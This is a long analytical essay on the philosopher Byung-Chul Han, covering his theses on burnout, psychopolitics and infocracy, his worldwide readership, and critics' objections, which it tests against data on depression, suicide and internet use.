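# Byung-Chul Han's critique of digital life: the objections to it and its worldwide readership

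## What does Byung-Chul Han say about digital life, and why do so many people read him?

Byung-Chul Han (born in Seoul in 1959) is a Korean-German philosopher who lives in Berlin and writes in German. He became well known for *The Burnout Society* (2010), an essay on why people who seem free to live as they like end up exhausted. He has since applied the same diagnosis to smartphones, social media, big data and artificial intelligence.

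In a 2015 interview with the Spanish journalist Alfonso Armada, *Nos sentimos libres mientras nos explotamos a nosotros mismos*, Han described how he came to philosophy. At 22 he told his parents that he was going to Germany to continue a metallurgy degree, because otherwise they would have stopped him. He then took up philosophy in a language he could neither speak nor read. He studied in Freiburg and Munich and finished a doctorate in 1994 on Martin Heidegger's concept of *Stimmung*, or attunement, the mood in which the world already matters to us before we form concepts about it. He later taught in Basel, Karlsruhe and Berlin.

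### The claims

*The Burnout Society* starts from the French philosopher Michel Foucault's picture of a "disciplinary society", in which prisons, barracks, schools and factories keep people in line with commands and prohibitions. Han thinks this picture is out of date because rich societies now motivate people with "you can" instead of "you must". He calls the typical person in them the achievement subject, who feels free, treats life as a project and drives themselves to exhaustion.

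Han calls this self-exploitation, and he told Armada that the resulting burnout begins in euphoria. In his account, a worker throws herself into a job that feels like self-realization, so she never feels the alienation Marx described, and she keeps going until she breaks. She works harder than a boss could make her work because she feels free the whole time. When she fails, she blames herself and not society, which is why, Han says, nobody revolts.

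Han's critique rests on two terms that he uses in book after book. Negativity is whatever resists us, such as pain, strangeness or delay. Positivity is its removal in favour of ease and sameness. His main example of positivity is the touchscreen, which is smooth to the finger and shows people more of what they already like. Yesurún Moreno reports in *Guía de lectura de Byung-Chul Han* that Han summed up his whole philosophy in a 2023 lecture in Porto with the sentence "the other disappears".

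Psychopolitics is Han's term for power that works by reading and steering people's minds through data rather than by disciplining their bodies. He often contrasts it with the police state in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which tortured people and abolished words. Smartphone users, in his account, post, share and press "like" voluntarily, and all of this activity also serves as surveillance. Infocracy, the subject of his 2021 book, is a form of rule in which information processing replaces democratic debate.

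Han's books are short. The German edition of *The Burnout Society* and the Stanford edition (2015) both have 72 pages. In *Five Ways to Read Byung-Chul Han*, Wyllie and Knepper, two American academics who co-wrote a critical introduction to Han, count about one book a year for thirty years, often with fewer than a hundred pages. His sentences are short and declarative, and he rarely uses data. When Armada asked why he wrote so briefly, Han replied that authors write thick books because they cannot think of the few sentences that would knock the world down.

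### How many readers?

The companies that would know how many copies Han has sold give only rough figures. Herder Editorial's *Guía de lectura Byung-Chul Han* puts sales in the "millions" and translations in the "dozens" of languages, but Herder is his main Spanish publisher and wrote the guide to help customers choose their next Han book. Moreno also puts sales in the millions and ranks Han as the most-read living philosopher, ahead of Slavoj Žižek and Judith Butler, but gives no source for either claim.

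Matthes & Seitz, which publishes Han in German, is more specific. It reports that *The Burnout Society* has been translated into more than 35 languages, and it lists 34 countries where it has sold the rights, including Mongolia, Egypt and Uzbekistan. It also gives "Print run: 15", which presumably means fifteen printings, compared with 6 for *The Transparency Society* (2012). Matthes & Seitz also has an interest in these figures, but an outsider can at least check the list of countries.

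The Brazilian figure is better evidence because it comes from an imprint page rather than an advertisement. The second edition of *Sociedade do cansaço* (2017) had reached its twelfth reprint by 2022, or roughly one every five months. Reprints can be any size, so we can't calculate the number of copies from this. It does show that Han sells on a scale that living philosophers almost never reach, though not who is the most-read philosopher in the world.

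### Spain and Latin America

Herder published *La sociedad del cansancio* in 2012. It followed with *The Transparency Society* in 2013 and *The Agony of Eros* and *Psychopolitics* in 2014, according to the review *Byung-Chul Han, La sociedad del cansancio* (2019) in a Madrid journal of political ideas. Larger publishers later published Han too. Taurus, an imprint of Penguin Random House, has *Vida contemplativa*, and Paidós has *La tonalidad del pensamiento* and *Sobre Dios*. Herder still sells *La sociedad del cansancio*, its first success with Han, and the Barcelona bookseller Documenta lists a fourth special edition of it.

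Official honours came more than a decade after Han found a wide readership. In May 2025 he won the Princess of Asturias Award for Communication and Humanities, one of Spain's most prestigious prizes, worth 50,000 euros. The jury chose him from 47 candidacies of 16 nationalities for his "brilliance" in interpreting the challenges of technological society, according to La Nación's *El filósofo Byung-Chul Han gana el premio Princesa de Asturias*. It also praised his extraordinary capacity to communicate new ideas precisely and directly (miGijón, 2025), so it was rewarding his style as well as his ideas. Han gave his acceptance speech in German on 24 October 2025, and the public broadcaster RTVE carried all ten minutes of it in *Discurso de Byung-Chul Han, Premio Princesa de Comunicación y Humanidades* (2025). Around the time of the ceremony, he told *El País* that a lot of people read him but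 he is no millionaire, as quoted in Briefly's *Byung-Chul Han, philosopher*.

Ramon Llull University in Barcelona gave Han an honorary doctorate in November 2026. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Filozof Byung-Chul Han'a İspanya'daki Ramon Llull Üniversitesince fahri doktora verildi*, the architecture and philosophy faculties proposed him jointly, a first in the university's history. The university said it chose him because he asks whether more possibilities and efficiency really mean more freedom or better human relations. Anadolu, Turkey's state news agency, sent its own reporter to the ceremony in a Barcelona basilica.

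Latin American readers encounter Han in magazines and universities as well as bookshops. In *El monje del enjambre* (2026), a profile in the Mexican university magazine Magis, América Pacheco calls him the most-read philosopher in the Spanish-speaking world over the past fifteen years. The praise has come with reservations. *Byung-Chul Han. Ensaísta feroz* (2018), in which the Argentine anthropologist Paula Sibilia presented him to Brazilian readers, describes his essays in its subheading as sharp and deep, with a touch of arrogance.

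### Korea

The Korean translation, *Piro sahoe* ("fatigue society"), was published in Seoul by Munhak kwa Chisŏngsa in March 2012, according to the edition list in Open Library's *Müdigkeitsgesellschaft* (2010). Second-hand accounts agree that it was an immediate success. The blog page *Byung-Chul Han* (2025), a copy of Korean Wikipedia, cites a report in the daily *Kyunghyang Shinmun* of 29 November 2012, three weeks before a presidential election, that the book topped a list of titles people would like to give the next president. The Swedish publisher of *Trötthetssamhället* advertises it as the book that several South Korean newspapers voted the most important of 2012. The Korean publisher of *The Scent of Time* recalls a book that "heated up Korean society" that year. Two of these three sources are publishers with books by Han to sell. The Wikipedia copy also mentions a 2013 article in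 which the theologian Choi Sung-soo proposed the Sabbath as a Christian response to Han's fatigue society, which is more convincing evidence because it suggests that people around him were discussing the book.

The publisher pitched the book to Koreans first on Han's reputation in Germany, then on the claim that his picture "largely matches" their own society. The sales text, preserved in Librairie Coréenne's *fatigue society*, a French bookshop's catalogue entry, cites as evidence the popularity of Korean self-help books that preach success through positive thinking. It also cites Huh Gak, a singer from a poor background who had won a television audition show on talent alone. Koreans had seen his victory as a glimpse of a fair world in which ability and success go together. The publisher invited them to see that ideal itself as part of the problem.

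Wyllie and Knepper recommend the documentary *The Burnout Society: Byung-Chul Han in Seoul/Berlin* (2015), by the artist Isabella Gresser, as an introduction to Han's ideas. Gresser follows Han through both cities and films Seoul's worn-out commuters, a stress treatment in which people lie in a coffin and rehearse their deaths, and bridge railings with illuminated messages for anyone thinking of jumping. The director Park Chan-wook describes working around the clock with crews on three continents and agrees with Han that a smartphone can be a "mobile labor camp". Wyllie and Knepper add that South Korea was among the poorest nations in 1960, is now among the wealthiest, and has the highest suicide rate in the developed world.

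### The English-speaking latecomers

Han's books first appeared in English in 2015. Two years later the critic Adrian Nathan West (2017), in *Media and Transparency*, already thought him "as good a candidate as any for philosopher of the moment". Mackay (2026), in *Byung-Chul Han and Contemporary Culture*, a call for papers for an academic conference in March 2027, counts more than twenty books in English since 2015. Matt Elmore (2026), in *Why Is Digital Freedom Making Us Exhausted and Sad?*, writes that Han's growing American audience is mostly outside the academy. Elmore also notes that *The New Yorker* called Han "The Internet's New Favorite Philosopher" in 2024, and finds the label ironic because Han keeps away from the online world. According to ArtReview's *Byung-Chul Han*, he has a broad following in the art world, though he also meets some scepticism there.

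### Why him?

The first explanation usually given for Han's popularity is that his books are short and clear. Herder offers it, the Asturias jury said something similar, and the Brazilian sociologist Elton Corbanezi, in *Sociedade do cansaço*, observes that a short book suits an age of speed and exhaustion. This is surely part of the reason, since a curious reader can finish one of his books in an evening. But *The Transparency Society* is also short and written in the same style, and it has gone through six printings, compared with fifteen for *The Burnout Society*. It came out two years later, which explains some of the gap, and the rest is probably due to its subject. Pacheco adds that Han's first decade of books, on Heidegger, Hegel and Zen, went unnoticed; attention came only with *The Burnout Society*, an essay on tiredness.

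That favours a second answer, which is that Han named something people already felt. Elmore gives it for *The Burnout Society*, and the psychoanalyst Josh Cohen describes it from the inside. Writing in Aeon, Cohen remembers a mixture of "gratitude and resentment" on finding his own half-formed intuitions set out in someone else's book. Herder, too, credits Han's eye for problems in which readers recognize themselves more than his accessibility. Nobody seems to have surveyed his readers, so the evidence is testimony, and it comes mostly from people who liked what they read. Still, it fits the printings, and it fits Korea, where the publisher sold the book on exactly this promise. (A reader's recognition is of course no proof that the diagnosis is right. Horoscopes get plenty of it.)

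Han gives a similar answer for Spain. He told Armada that he understood Spaniards well because South Korea had already been through what they were suffering. After the Asian financial crisis, he said, the International Monetary Fund arrived "like a devil" who gave Koreans money and stole their souls, and competition, depression and shame followed. The timing in Spain lends his account some support, since Herder's translation came out in 2012, during the worst of the euro crisis. But Spain's bank rescue that year used European money, with the IMF only monitoring, and *Piro sahoe* reached Korean shops some fifteen years after the crash there. A long period of insecurity may well have made people receptive in both countries, but it cannot explain Han's readership in Denmark.

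Steady translation also helps explain his readership. One Spanish edition can serve some twenty countries, and an author who publishes a new book every year gives newspapers a regular reason to interview him. The timing partly supports this explanation. Spanish readers had five of his books by early 2015, when English readers had none, and observers still single out his Spanish-speaking audience. But publishers do not buy twenty books by an author whose first one failed, so translation supplied a demand that already existed, and one of the other explanations is still needed to account for that demand.

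Social media probably also brought Han readers. Wyllie and Knepper report, from an informal search on X, that there is more discussion of him in Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish than in German or English. His style helps, because his sentences make sense out of context. On 4 December 2026, Natália Martins (2026), in *Byung-Chul Han, filósofo*, an article for the Brazilian technology site Xataka, used as a headline his remark that the pressure to perform causes exhaustion depression. The line comes from *The Burnout Society* and was by then sixteen years old. But social media cannot explain the first waves of readers, in Germany in 2010 and in Korea in 2012, when the book received heavy press coverage.

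Han's own explanation is the strangest: his books find readers above all in Catholic countries, because they are Catholic books and he is a Catholic. Moreno, whose guide was published by the conservative Spanish think tank Fundación Disenso, quotes him as saying this to an audience in Lisbon in April 2023. The explanation fits Han's readership in Spain, Portugal, Brazil and Spanish America, but not in Turkey or in South Korea, where Catholics are about a tenth of the population. Moreno also has a political stake in the remark, since he wants to claim Han for the conservative side.

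Catholicism may at least help explain how Han's work was distributed, whatever his readers believe. Many of the institutions that brought him to these readers are Catholic. Herder grew out of a Catholic publishing house in Freiburg, and his Brazilian publisher, Vozes, is Franciscan. The Mexican magazine that profiled him belongs to a Jesuit university, and another Jesuit university, in southern Brazil, republished Sibilia's essay. Editors at such institutions would have had little trouble with a writer who praises ritual, silence and contemplation.

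### Philosopher or popularizer?

For general readers, Han is now a main point of entry to a German tradition of thinking about technology that is hard to read in the original. From Heidegger he takes the idea that technology is more than a set of tools, because it changes how things appear to us, until everything looks like a resource waiting to be used. He shares with the Frankfurt School, the circle around Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, the suspicion that modern capitalism controls people through their pleasures at least as firmly as through force. He differs from the Frankfurt School on one major point. According to Wyllie and Knepper, critical theorists usually look for the hidden structures by which one group dominates another, while Han places the struggle within the individual.

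Commentators still disagree about whether this makes him a philosopher or a gifted popularizer, and the Asturias award intensified the dispute. In December 2025 the Spanish-language monthly *El Diplo* published an attack by Iván Darío Ávila Gaitán, titled in translation "A prize for philosophy without philosophizing". Sofía Ceballos (2026), in *Byung-Chul Han no tiene la culpa (de que lo queramos tanto)*, replied in the same publication that parts of the criticism rested on mistakes about what Han thinks. In Argentina, La Nación's *Byung-Chul Han* defends him by criticizing his critics. Its author, who has written a book on Han, argues that many who dismiss him as "light" are envious and make their living by repeating his themes without credit. That may be true of some of them, though he names nobody, and envy would not make their criticism wrong.

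Han sees no need to excuse his popularity. He told the *Korea JoongAng Daily* in 2013 that philosophy is losing ground because philosophers write "such difficult books that nobody dares to read". He told *ArtReview* that he practises philosophy as art. When Armada asked him whether philosophy was a literary genre or a scientific discipline, he said it was neither. Asked what it was, he looked out of the window for four minutes before giving a reply that the published interview leaves out.

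Han often explains other people's ideas to a wider public, but "popularizer" is probably the wrong word for him, because the thesis that made him famous is his own and contradicts both Foucault and Marx. The more damaging charge is that he asserts this thesis where a philosopher would argue for it.

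## Do his short books argue and give evidence for what they assert?

Jesús Zamora Bonilla, a philosopher of science at Spain's national distance university, writes in *El infierno de Byung-Chul Han* (2022) that Han's books contain almost no arguments. He says Han sets one very short sentence after another, many of them brilliant, and occasionally supports them with a quotation from someone who agrees. He adds that Han repeats himself so much that one could shuffle the chapters of his last ten or fifteen books, bind every dozen chapters as a new book, and fool most people who did not already know him.

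He did not try this, and it would prove less than it seems to, since newcomers to Nietzsche would probably fail to notice a shuffled Nietzsche too. Han's views have also changed. Wyllie and Knepper point out that *The Burnout Society* treats the old society of commands and the new society of achievement as opposites, while the later *Psychopolitics* describes how they mix. Still, Han does repeat himself, and Zamora Bonilla is probably right that many fans enjoy the repetition.

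Han's use of quotations is a bigger problem. Rappolt, in *The Spirit of Hope by Byung-Chul Han*, says Han "cartwheel[s]" through three centuries of thinkers in three pages and accuses him of "manufacturing authority" by placing himself among them. West similarly objects that Han cites his favourite thinkers in *The Agony of Eros* as if a citation were evidence. Quoting Heidegger shows what Heidegger thought but doesn't show that it is true.

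But "almost no arguments" goes too far. Leiva Rubio, in *Byung-Chul Han o el arte de hacerse famoso*, compares Han's paragraphs to badly stuck post-its, but the passage he gives as an example does contain an argument. Han writes that duty has a limit while being able to do things has none, so the compulsion that comes from being able is unlimited. This argument lacks a premise. A woman who could learn Portuguese, run a marathon and start a company feels no compulsion unless she also believes she ought to do whatever she can. Wyllie and Knepper supply this premise when they explain Han's theory, and with it the argument works reasonably well. But the premise is a claim about what people actually feel and how many of them feel it, which nobody can settle by thinking about the words "duty" and "can".

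### Philosophy as art

Han doesn't accept that he owes his readers arguments of the usual kind. In the ArtReview interview *Byung-Chul Han*, he calls his philosophy art and says his books use a "haiku effect": "I say: It-is-so." The sentence then makes sense to everyone, he says. Elmore defends the books in similar terms, as works that "think in movements rather than arguments". On this view, Han is trying to change how a reader sees something familiar, such as a phone or a full calendar, and a proof would not help. Zamora Bonilla comes close to agreeing, though he means it as an insult. He says it would be unfair to judge the books as treatises, because Han is more like a cartoonist or a rapper.

 

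This defence suits only some of what he writes. He quotes a haiku by Bashō in which the first snow bends the leaves of a daffodil. Bashō is reporting one thing he saw, and nobody needs statistics to accept it. But in the same interview Han says that people today "feel lonelier than ever", which compares everyone alive with everyone before them. He also calls philosophy "truth-speaking" and says his task is to explain what kind of society we live in, so it is fair to ask whether his explanation is true.

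Han's best answer is that he is doing phenomenology, which describes how things appear in experience. He tells ArtReview that work ends at some point but the pressure to perform follows people into their sleep. Readers can check this against their own nights, but they would need other evidence to know how many people sleep badly or whether their grandparents' generation slept better.

### An age of depression?

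*The Burnout Society* opens by comparing historical periods. Han writes that every age has its signature illnesses. He says that antibiotics ended the bacterial age and that immunology has ended the viral one, even though people still fear an influenza pandemic. He describes the illnesses of the early twenty-first century as "neuronal" and names depression, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), borderline personality disorder and burnout.

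Han published this in 2010, ten years before COVID-19. Steven Knepper, Ethan Stoneman and Robert Wyllie are sympathetic to him, but in their critical introduction *Byung-Chul Han* (2024) they concede that the pandemic, among other events, contradicts the book so thoroughly that some readers may struggle to finish its first two chapters. In Han's defence, he was saying which illnesses typify a period, not forecasting that no new virus would come. But his reason, that immunology had dealt with viruses, was wrong. It was already doubtful in 2010, because antibiotics had not ended bacterial disease either. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year.

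Zamora Bonilla disputes the other half of the claim, that depression marks our age. He grants that people pay more attention to mental illness than they used to, but says this doesn't prove there is an epidemic, just as the number of fillings doesn't prove that teeth have got worse since 1800. He also cites suicide rates, calling suicide the most tragic manifestation of these illnesses. From the early 1990s to 2017, the world rate fell from 16 to 10 per 100,000 people a year. The rate fell from 21 to 7 in China and stayed at 16 in Japan. In South Korea it rose from about 11 to a little more than double that, and Zamora Bonilla suggests that Han may have assumed the whole world was like his native country.

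Newer figures show the same decline. The World Health Organization's latest estimates, summarized in IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), put the global suicide rate at 8.9 per 100,000 in 2021, 35% lower than in 2000. Human Progress' *Global suicide rate dropped significantly between 2000 and 2021* quotes the regional breakdown, which shows a 48% fall in Europe but a 17% rise in the Americas.

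Suicide is a poor measure of depression, though, and a worse one of burnout. Most depressed people do not kill themselves, and the number who do also depends on other things, such as access to guns or poison. Depression is more common among women, yet 519,000 of the 746,000 people who died by suicide in 2021 were men, according to HealthDay's *1990 to 2021 Saw Global Decline in Mortality Rate for Suicide*. Work could burn out millions more people without any change in the suicide rate.

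Direct estimates of depression from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates how common illnesses are in every country, support Han more. *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators, 2026) reports the study's latest mental health results, which allow a rough check of all four illnesses on Han's list. The rates below are cases per 100,000 people, adjusted for changes in the population's age.

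| Illness Han names | 1990 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (major depressive disorder) | 1,993 | 2,816 | +41% |
| ADHD | 1,130 | 1,110 | −2% |
| Borderline personality disorder (only as part of a wider group of personality disorders) | 1,483 | 1,480 | 0% |
| Burnout | no estimate | no estimate | – |

So depression has become more common, ADHD has not, and the figures cannot show what happened to the other two. (Eating disorders, which Zamora Bonilla criticizes Han for ignoring, did increase: anorexia by 17% and bulimia by 22%. They would have suited a theory of self-optimization better than ADHD does.)

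The timing of the rise in depression is awkward for Han, who separated the viral age from the neuronal one. The rate rose by about 13% between 1990 and 2019, and the uncertainty ranges for those two years overlap widely. It then rose by 24% in 2020 alone and has stayed near that level. About two-thirds of the increase since 1990, and so most of the evidence for a neuronal age, therefore came in the first year of a viral pandemic.

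Zamora Bonilla's point about fillings applies less to these numbers, because the estimates for depression use surveys of the general population and exclude patient samples, so more visits to the doctor would not raise them. But people may be more willing to admit symptoms to an interviewer than they were in 1990. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Nearly 1.2 billion people worldwide suffer from mental health disorders* (2026), the clinical psychologist Jorge Aguado warns that better detection may explain part of the increase, while the methodologist Juan Ramón Barrada thinks the upward trend is clear. Elisabet Domínguez, a psychologist, adds that 75 countries have no data of their own and that most of the diagnostic surveys predate 2019, so the figures for the pandemic years rely heavily on modelling.

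Even a real rise in depression would not show that Han is right about its cause. *Over Three Decades of Mental Health in Sub‐Saharan Africa*, which uses the same project's data, finds that depressive disorders there rose by 28% between 1990 and 2023. That is about the same as the worldwide rise when the global figures include dysthymia, a milder and longer-lasting depression. If self-exploitation in rich, digital societies were driving the trend, one would expect a smaller rise in Africa. The match may be partly an artefact, though, because the model fills gaps in African data with patterns from elsewhere. The overall burden of mental illness gives Han a little support, since it is about 18% higher in the most developed fifth of countries than in the middle fifth.

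The model also uses factors such as sexual violence against children, deaths in war and, since the pandemic, deaths from COVID-19 to help predict how much depression a country has. These harms all come from outside a person. Han's theory is that such harms are giving way to ones people inflict on themselves, and that an excess of positivity causes the new illnesses.

### Is depression narcissistic?

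Han makes a more specific claim about causes in *In the Swarm* (2013). He calls depression a narcissistic illness in which a person has an exaggerated and overloaded relation to herself, hears only her own echo and finally drowns in it. He thinks society is becoming more narcissistic and that Twitter and Facebook make this worse.

West finds little support for this claim in the medical literature or in what sufferers say. Zamora Bonilla thinks it is also unfair to them, because it suggests that they could recover by being a little less self-centred. He notes that Mesopotamian tablets from the second millennium BC, long before social media, already describe the symptoms.

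Han can answer part of this. By narcissism he seems to mean self-absorption rather than vanity. A person who lies awake going over her failures is absorbed in herself without liking herself, and such brooding is a familiar part of depression. He also blames society for the condition, so he is not telling patients to pull themselves together. But Han says that the self-absorption comes first, and brooding could just as well be a result of depression as its cause. He offers an image, the echo, but no reason to prefer one order to the other, which isn't enough to support a claim about what makes people ill.

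### Who is the achievement subject?

West's other objection is that Han describes a small part of humanity as if it were the whole. West pointed out in 2017 that only one in four adults worldwide worked full time, that agriculture was still the largest field of employment and that less than half the world had an internet connection. He found Han's picture of people "eternally tapping and pinching touchscreens" suggestive, but thought it did not describe how most people lived.

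The internet figure is now out of date. ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) estimates that 6 billion people, about three-quarters of the world, were online in 2025. What Han says about smartphones and social media could now apply to most people, so that part of West's objection is much weaker.

The part about work has not weakened in the same way, but West's figure was never a good test of it. He gives no source for the one in four, which resembles a figure that the polling company Gallup used to publish. Gallup's figure counted only people who worked at least thirty hours a week for an employer. Even an up-to-date count of that kind would leave out the self-employed, although Han's achievement subject is above all an entrepreneur of herself, and would include many people who work under a foreman.

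Han's theory depends on whether people drive themselves, feel free while they do it and blame themselves when they fail. Internet access is not evidence of this either way. A street trader who takes orders on her phone is online and may work seventy hours a week, but she does it because she needs the money and is unlikely to mistake it for self-realization. West concedes that insecure work pushes people to keep retraining and to treat a shift in the market as a personal shortcoming, which is close to what Han describes, but he doubts how far workers have come to believe in it. A survey could find out by asking exhausted people why they work so much and whom they hold responsible.

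When ArtReview asked Han whether his complaints concerned only certain groups, he replied that there was no difference between Rome, New York and Seoul. All three are big cities in rich countries. His defenders Wyllie and Knepper are more careful, applying the theory to "the developed world" and to people in places like Berlin and Seoul who live in free societies. This narrower claim is much easier to believe, but it means the "we" in Han's books refers to a minority of people.

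### What a diagnosis can do without data

Han's description of burnout can be useful even without a count of the people it fits. In *The winter of civilisation*, Cohen recalls that *The Burnout Society* reminded him of his first years as an academic. Research was the one achievement that counted, but teaching, marking and committee meetings always came first. In the few hours left, he would return to an article, realize that he had to read a dozen more sources before he could start, and notice how tired he was, unable either to work or to stop working.

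Han helped Cohen see a pattern in what might otherwise have seemed only a run of bad evenings, which no prevalence figure could have done. But the example doesn't fully fit Han's theory. Cohen's university required the teaching, marking and meetings, and he needed the research to advance in his job. Much of what wore him out was ordinary obligation, the "you must", and the pressure of "you can" added to it.

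The *Critical Introduction* makes the fullest case for Han's method. It argues that critical theorists who look only for domination by others overlook the harm that people do to themselves, and that Han exaggerates to make that harm visible. He understands theory as "highly selective narration", which makes a confusing subject easier to follow by leaving most of it out. Church Life Journal's *Speaking About God* attributes his urgency to a fear that modern life is making solutions to its own problems unthinkable.

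This is a good defence of exaggeration as a way to start an inquiry. Theories in every field leave things out, and a cautious book about how workplace discipline and personal ambition interact would probably not have reached Cohen. But a caricature works because the viewer already knows the face. Someone who opens *The Burnout Society* to learn about depression cannot tell which sentences Han has exaggerated, and will probably take the first page as fact.

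Wyllie and Knepper themselves call the book's contrast between two kinds of society Han's "starkest and least plausible". They go on to defend a more modest claim, that he has a point about compulsive e-mail checkers, workaholics, gym rats and hustlers. Most readers will know a few people like that, but this falls far short of showing that they suffer from the signature illness of an age.

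## Is his picture of digital society too dark, and does it leave out politics?

Han's exaggerations are nearly all pessimistic. In his books, love, art, work, time and storytelling have all got worse, usually in part because of digital technology. Cohen, who recognized himself in *The Burnout Society*, suspected after reading further that Han's polemic had become formulaic.

### Nothing but loss

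Cohen quotes three claims, each from a different book by Han: that the time in which there was such a thing as the Other is over, that the unconscious plays no part in depression, and that a "total abolition of remoteness" is underway. None of these claims allows for an exception. Han condemns the smoothness of digital culture, but Cohen thinks Han's own prose has an "inverse smoothness" because nothing interrupts its gloom.

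Cohen's main example is Han's treatment of Jeff Koons, the American artist known for huge, mirror-finished balloon animals. In *Saving Beauty* (2015), Han says that Koons's work has no injuries, ruptures or seams and needs no interpretation. Cohen objects that Han doesn't distinguish between Koons's works, which also include floating basketballs and pornographic self-portraits. He then considers one piece, a mirrored silhouette of a bear with no features. He suggests that its blankness shuts the viewer out, which gives it the resistance that Han finds missing.

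On that reading, a perfectly smooth surface counts as resistance because it is blank. Almost anything would then count, and Han's distinction between negativity and positivity would stop meaning much. Cohen's complaint about inattention is stronger, because Han says digital life keeps people from lingering over particular things, yet he dismisses an artist's whole career without lingering over any of it. Someone who writes this monotonously would probably not notice if some things weren't getting worse, though the prose could still be accurate if everything were.

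Han's own success is one exception. La Nación's *Byung-Chul Han, al recibir el Premio Princesa de Asturias* (2025) quotes him telling his audience in Oviedo that his texts have irritated people and made them nervous but have also woken many up. If he is right, people can still come across something strange and let it change them.

Cohen also finds a better model in Han's earlier work. *Absence* (2007), on the thought and culture of the Far East, contains patient descriptions of tempura batter, stone gardens and the way two people bow to each other while looking at nobody. Cohen wishes Han would write like this about the present, describing one artwork, place or person instead of the logic of a whole society.

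### Hope without a programme

Han rejects the label of pessimist. In *The Spirit of Hope* (2024), he writes that pessimists are as stubborn as optimists because neither can see that things might take an unexpected turn. In *La Tecnología Digital en la Filosofía de Byung-Chul Han*, a master's thesis from Bucaramanga, Colombia, Chang Pérez (2024) quotes this passage as a description of Han himself.

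In the book, Han does answer the charge that he sees only loss. According to Sánchez-Jordán (2025), who reviewed the Spanish edition, Han thinks hope grows out of despair, and the deeper the despair, the more intense the hope. Without despair, he thinks, there would only be optimism. He argues against Albert Camus, who saw hope as resignation, and Hannah Arendt, who thought hope comes from acting and people can act without it. For Han, hope is what moves people to start something new.

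On this view, his dark descriptions have a purpose, because readers will not start to hope unless they first feel despair. This defence is a little too convenient, since it can excuse any amount of gloom as preparation for hope. It also fits poorly with his interest in depression, which often takes away hope as well as energy. A very dark book might rouse one reader and strengthen another's belief that nothing can be done.

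Cohen's other complaint, about *Vita Contemplativa* (2022), is that there is no way to get from the dark present Han describes to his ideal. In the book, Han argues that nothing new can be invented without inactivity. He takes his ideal from the German Romantic poet Novalis, who imagined a "republic of the living" that would unite people with one another and with nature. Cohen finds this beautiful and impossible. But he understands why Han offers no programme for reaching it, since a programme would turn contemplation into one more means to an end.

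Church Life Journal's *Byung-Chul Han and the Subversive Power of Contemplation* finds more of a path from contemplation to action in an earlier book, *The Scent of Time*. Han says there that contemplation without action is blind and action without contemplation is empty. This makes sense for an individual. Someone who spends a month doing very little may realize that she hates her job and leave it. But she needs savings to do that, and Aguilera (2026) raises that kind of objection in the title *Byung Chul Han y el privilegio de la contemplación*, which calls contemplation a privilege.

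Han's latest book recommends more modest remedies for social disintegration and a lack of solidarity, namely attention and courtesy, according to Tomàs (2026) in *El respeto, el antídoto de Byung-Chul Han ante tanta desvergüenza*. A street trader can practise both, but courtesy will not change the terms on which a platform pays its drivers, and critics of *Infocracy* think Han has little to say about such problems.

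### Which democracy?

*Infocracy* (2021) is the fairest test of the political objection because its subject is democracy. In *Between Critique and Determinism*, Sánchez Lorda (2026) praises the book's clarity and its account of filter bubbles, in which algorithms keep showing people what they already believe. But she points out that Han never says which model of democracy he means.

The omission matters because the damage a filter bubble does depends on the model of democracy. If democracy is mainly a way of removing bad governments, people can still do that from inside a bubble, but bubbles could ruin a democracy in which citizens reason together until the better argument wins. Han presumably has the second model in mind, because he writes about discourse and "communicative action", terms from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. If he said so openly, he would have to show when citizens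 last reasoned together in this way and how many took part.

Sánchez Lorda's second objection is that Han leaves users no room to act. In Han's account, digital communities are "incapable of acting politically" and people online form a swarm, not a mass. The Battleground's *Dreaming of Another Politics* (2022) describes Han's quarrel with Antonio Negri, the Italian Marxist who hoped that a diverse "multitude" would change the world. Han replied that capitalism has split people into isolated individuals who cannot form a critical project together or carry one out.

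Sánchez Lorda counters by citing the sociologist Manuel Castells, whose *Networks of Outrage and Hope* (2015) studies the Arab Spring, Occupy Wall Street and the Spanish *Indignados*. Han could answer that these movements grew quickly and then faded, as one would expect of a swarm. That describes Occupy well, but it doesn't fit Spain, where the 2011 protests helped give rise to Podemos, a party that entered the national government in 2020.

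South Korea is a harder case for him. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, the opposition leader Lee Jae-myung livestreamed his journey to parliament and asked people to join him there. Thousands came, and lawmakers voted against martial law within hours. Phones were not the only reason, since Koreans had plenty of practice at protest, but people following events on screens did act together quickly. Han would have to replace "incapable" with a more useful claim about when digital communities manage to act.

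### Who rules?

Han opens *Infocracy* by saying that power now depends on access to information and no longer on owning the means of production. In *La engañosa idea de la infocracia*, Pibernat Vila (2024) argues that this premise is wrong. The large corporations that hold the information have owners, she argues, so ownership matters as much as it did before. She adds that information has no interests and makes no political decisions. In her view, Han treats new technology as something that simply happens to a society.

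She adds that Han says little about capitalism and nothing about social class. The first criticism is unfair, since Han discusses "information capitalism" in the book and complains that it turns people into "consumer cattle". But she is right about class, and Sánchez Lorda also notes that Han does not divide society into classes.

A recent case supports Pibernat Vila. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, dismissed much of its staff and restored banned accounts. Users soon saw a different mix of posts because the company had a new owner, not because of anything in the nature of information.

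Han's earlier work suggests a reply. In *What Is Power?* (2005), as Cohen explains, he argues that power is greatest when it is invisible and people take it for granted, so we should not expect an infocracy to have a visible ruler. But someone still holds that power and makes money from it, even if nobody notices. Han says that influencers on YouTube exploit themselves while feeling free, but they also make videos for a company that decides which ones people see and what share of the advertising revenue the influencers get.

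Accepting this objection would change Han's theory more than accepting any of the others. In *The Burnout Society*, exhausted people blame only themselves, so they do not revolt. But if a company profits from their exhaustion and sets some of the conditions for it, they can bargain with the company, and a parliament can regulate it. They might still blame themselves, but they would be partly mistaken.

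### Foucault's prison

Han thinks psychopolitics has replaced the kinds of power Foucault described, discipline and biopolitics (the management of a population's health, births and deaths). But in Foucault's account, new techniques of power usually join the old ones. *Han, lector de Foucault* (2020) adds that biopolitics already worked by encouraging people as well as by forbidding things. Power that works by encouragement is therefore less new than Han suggests.

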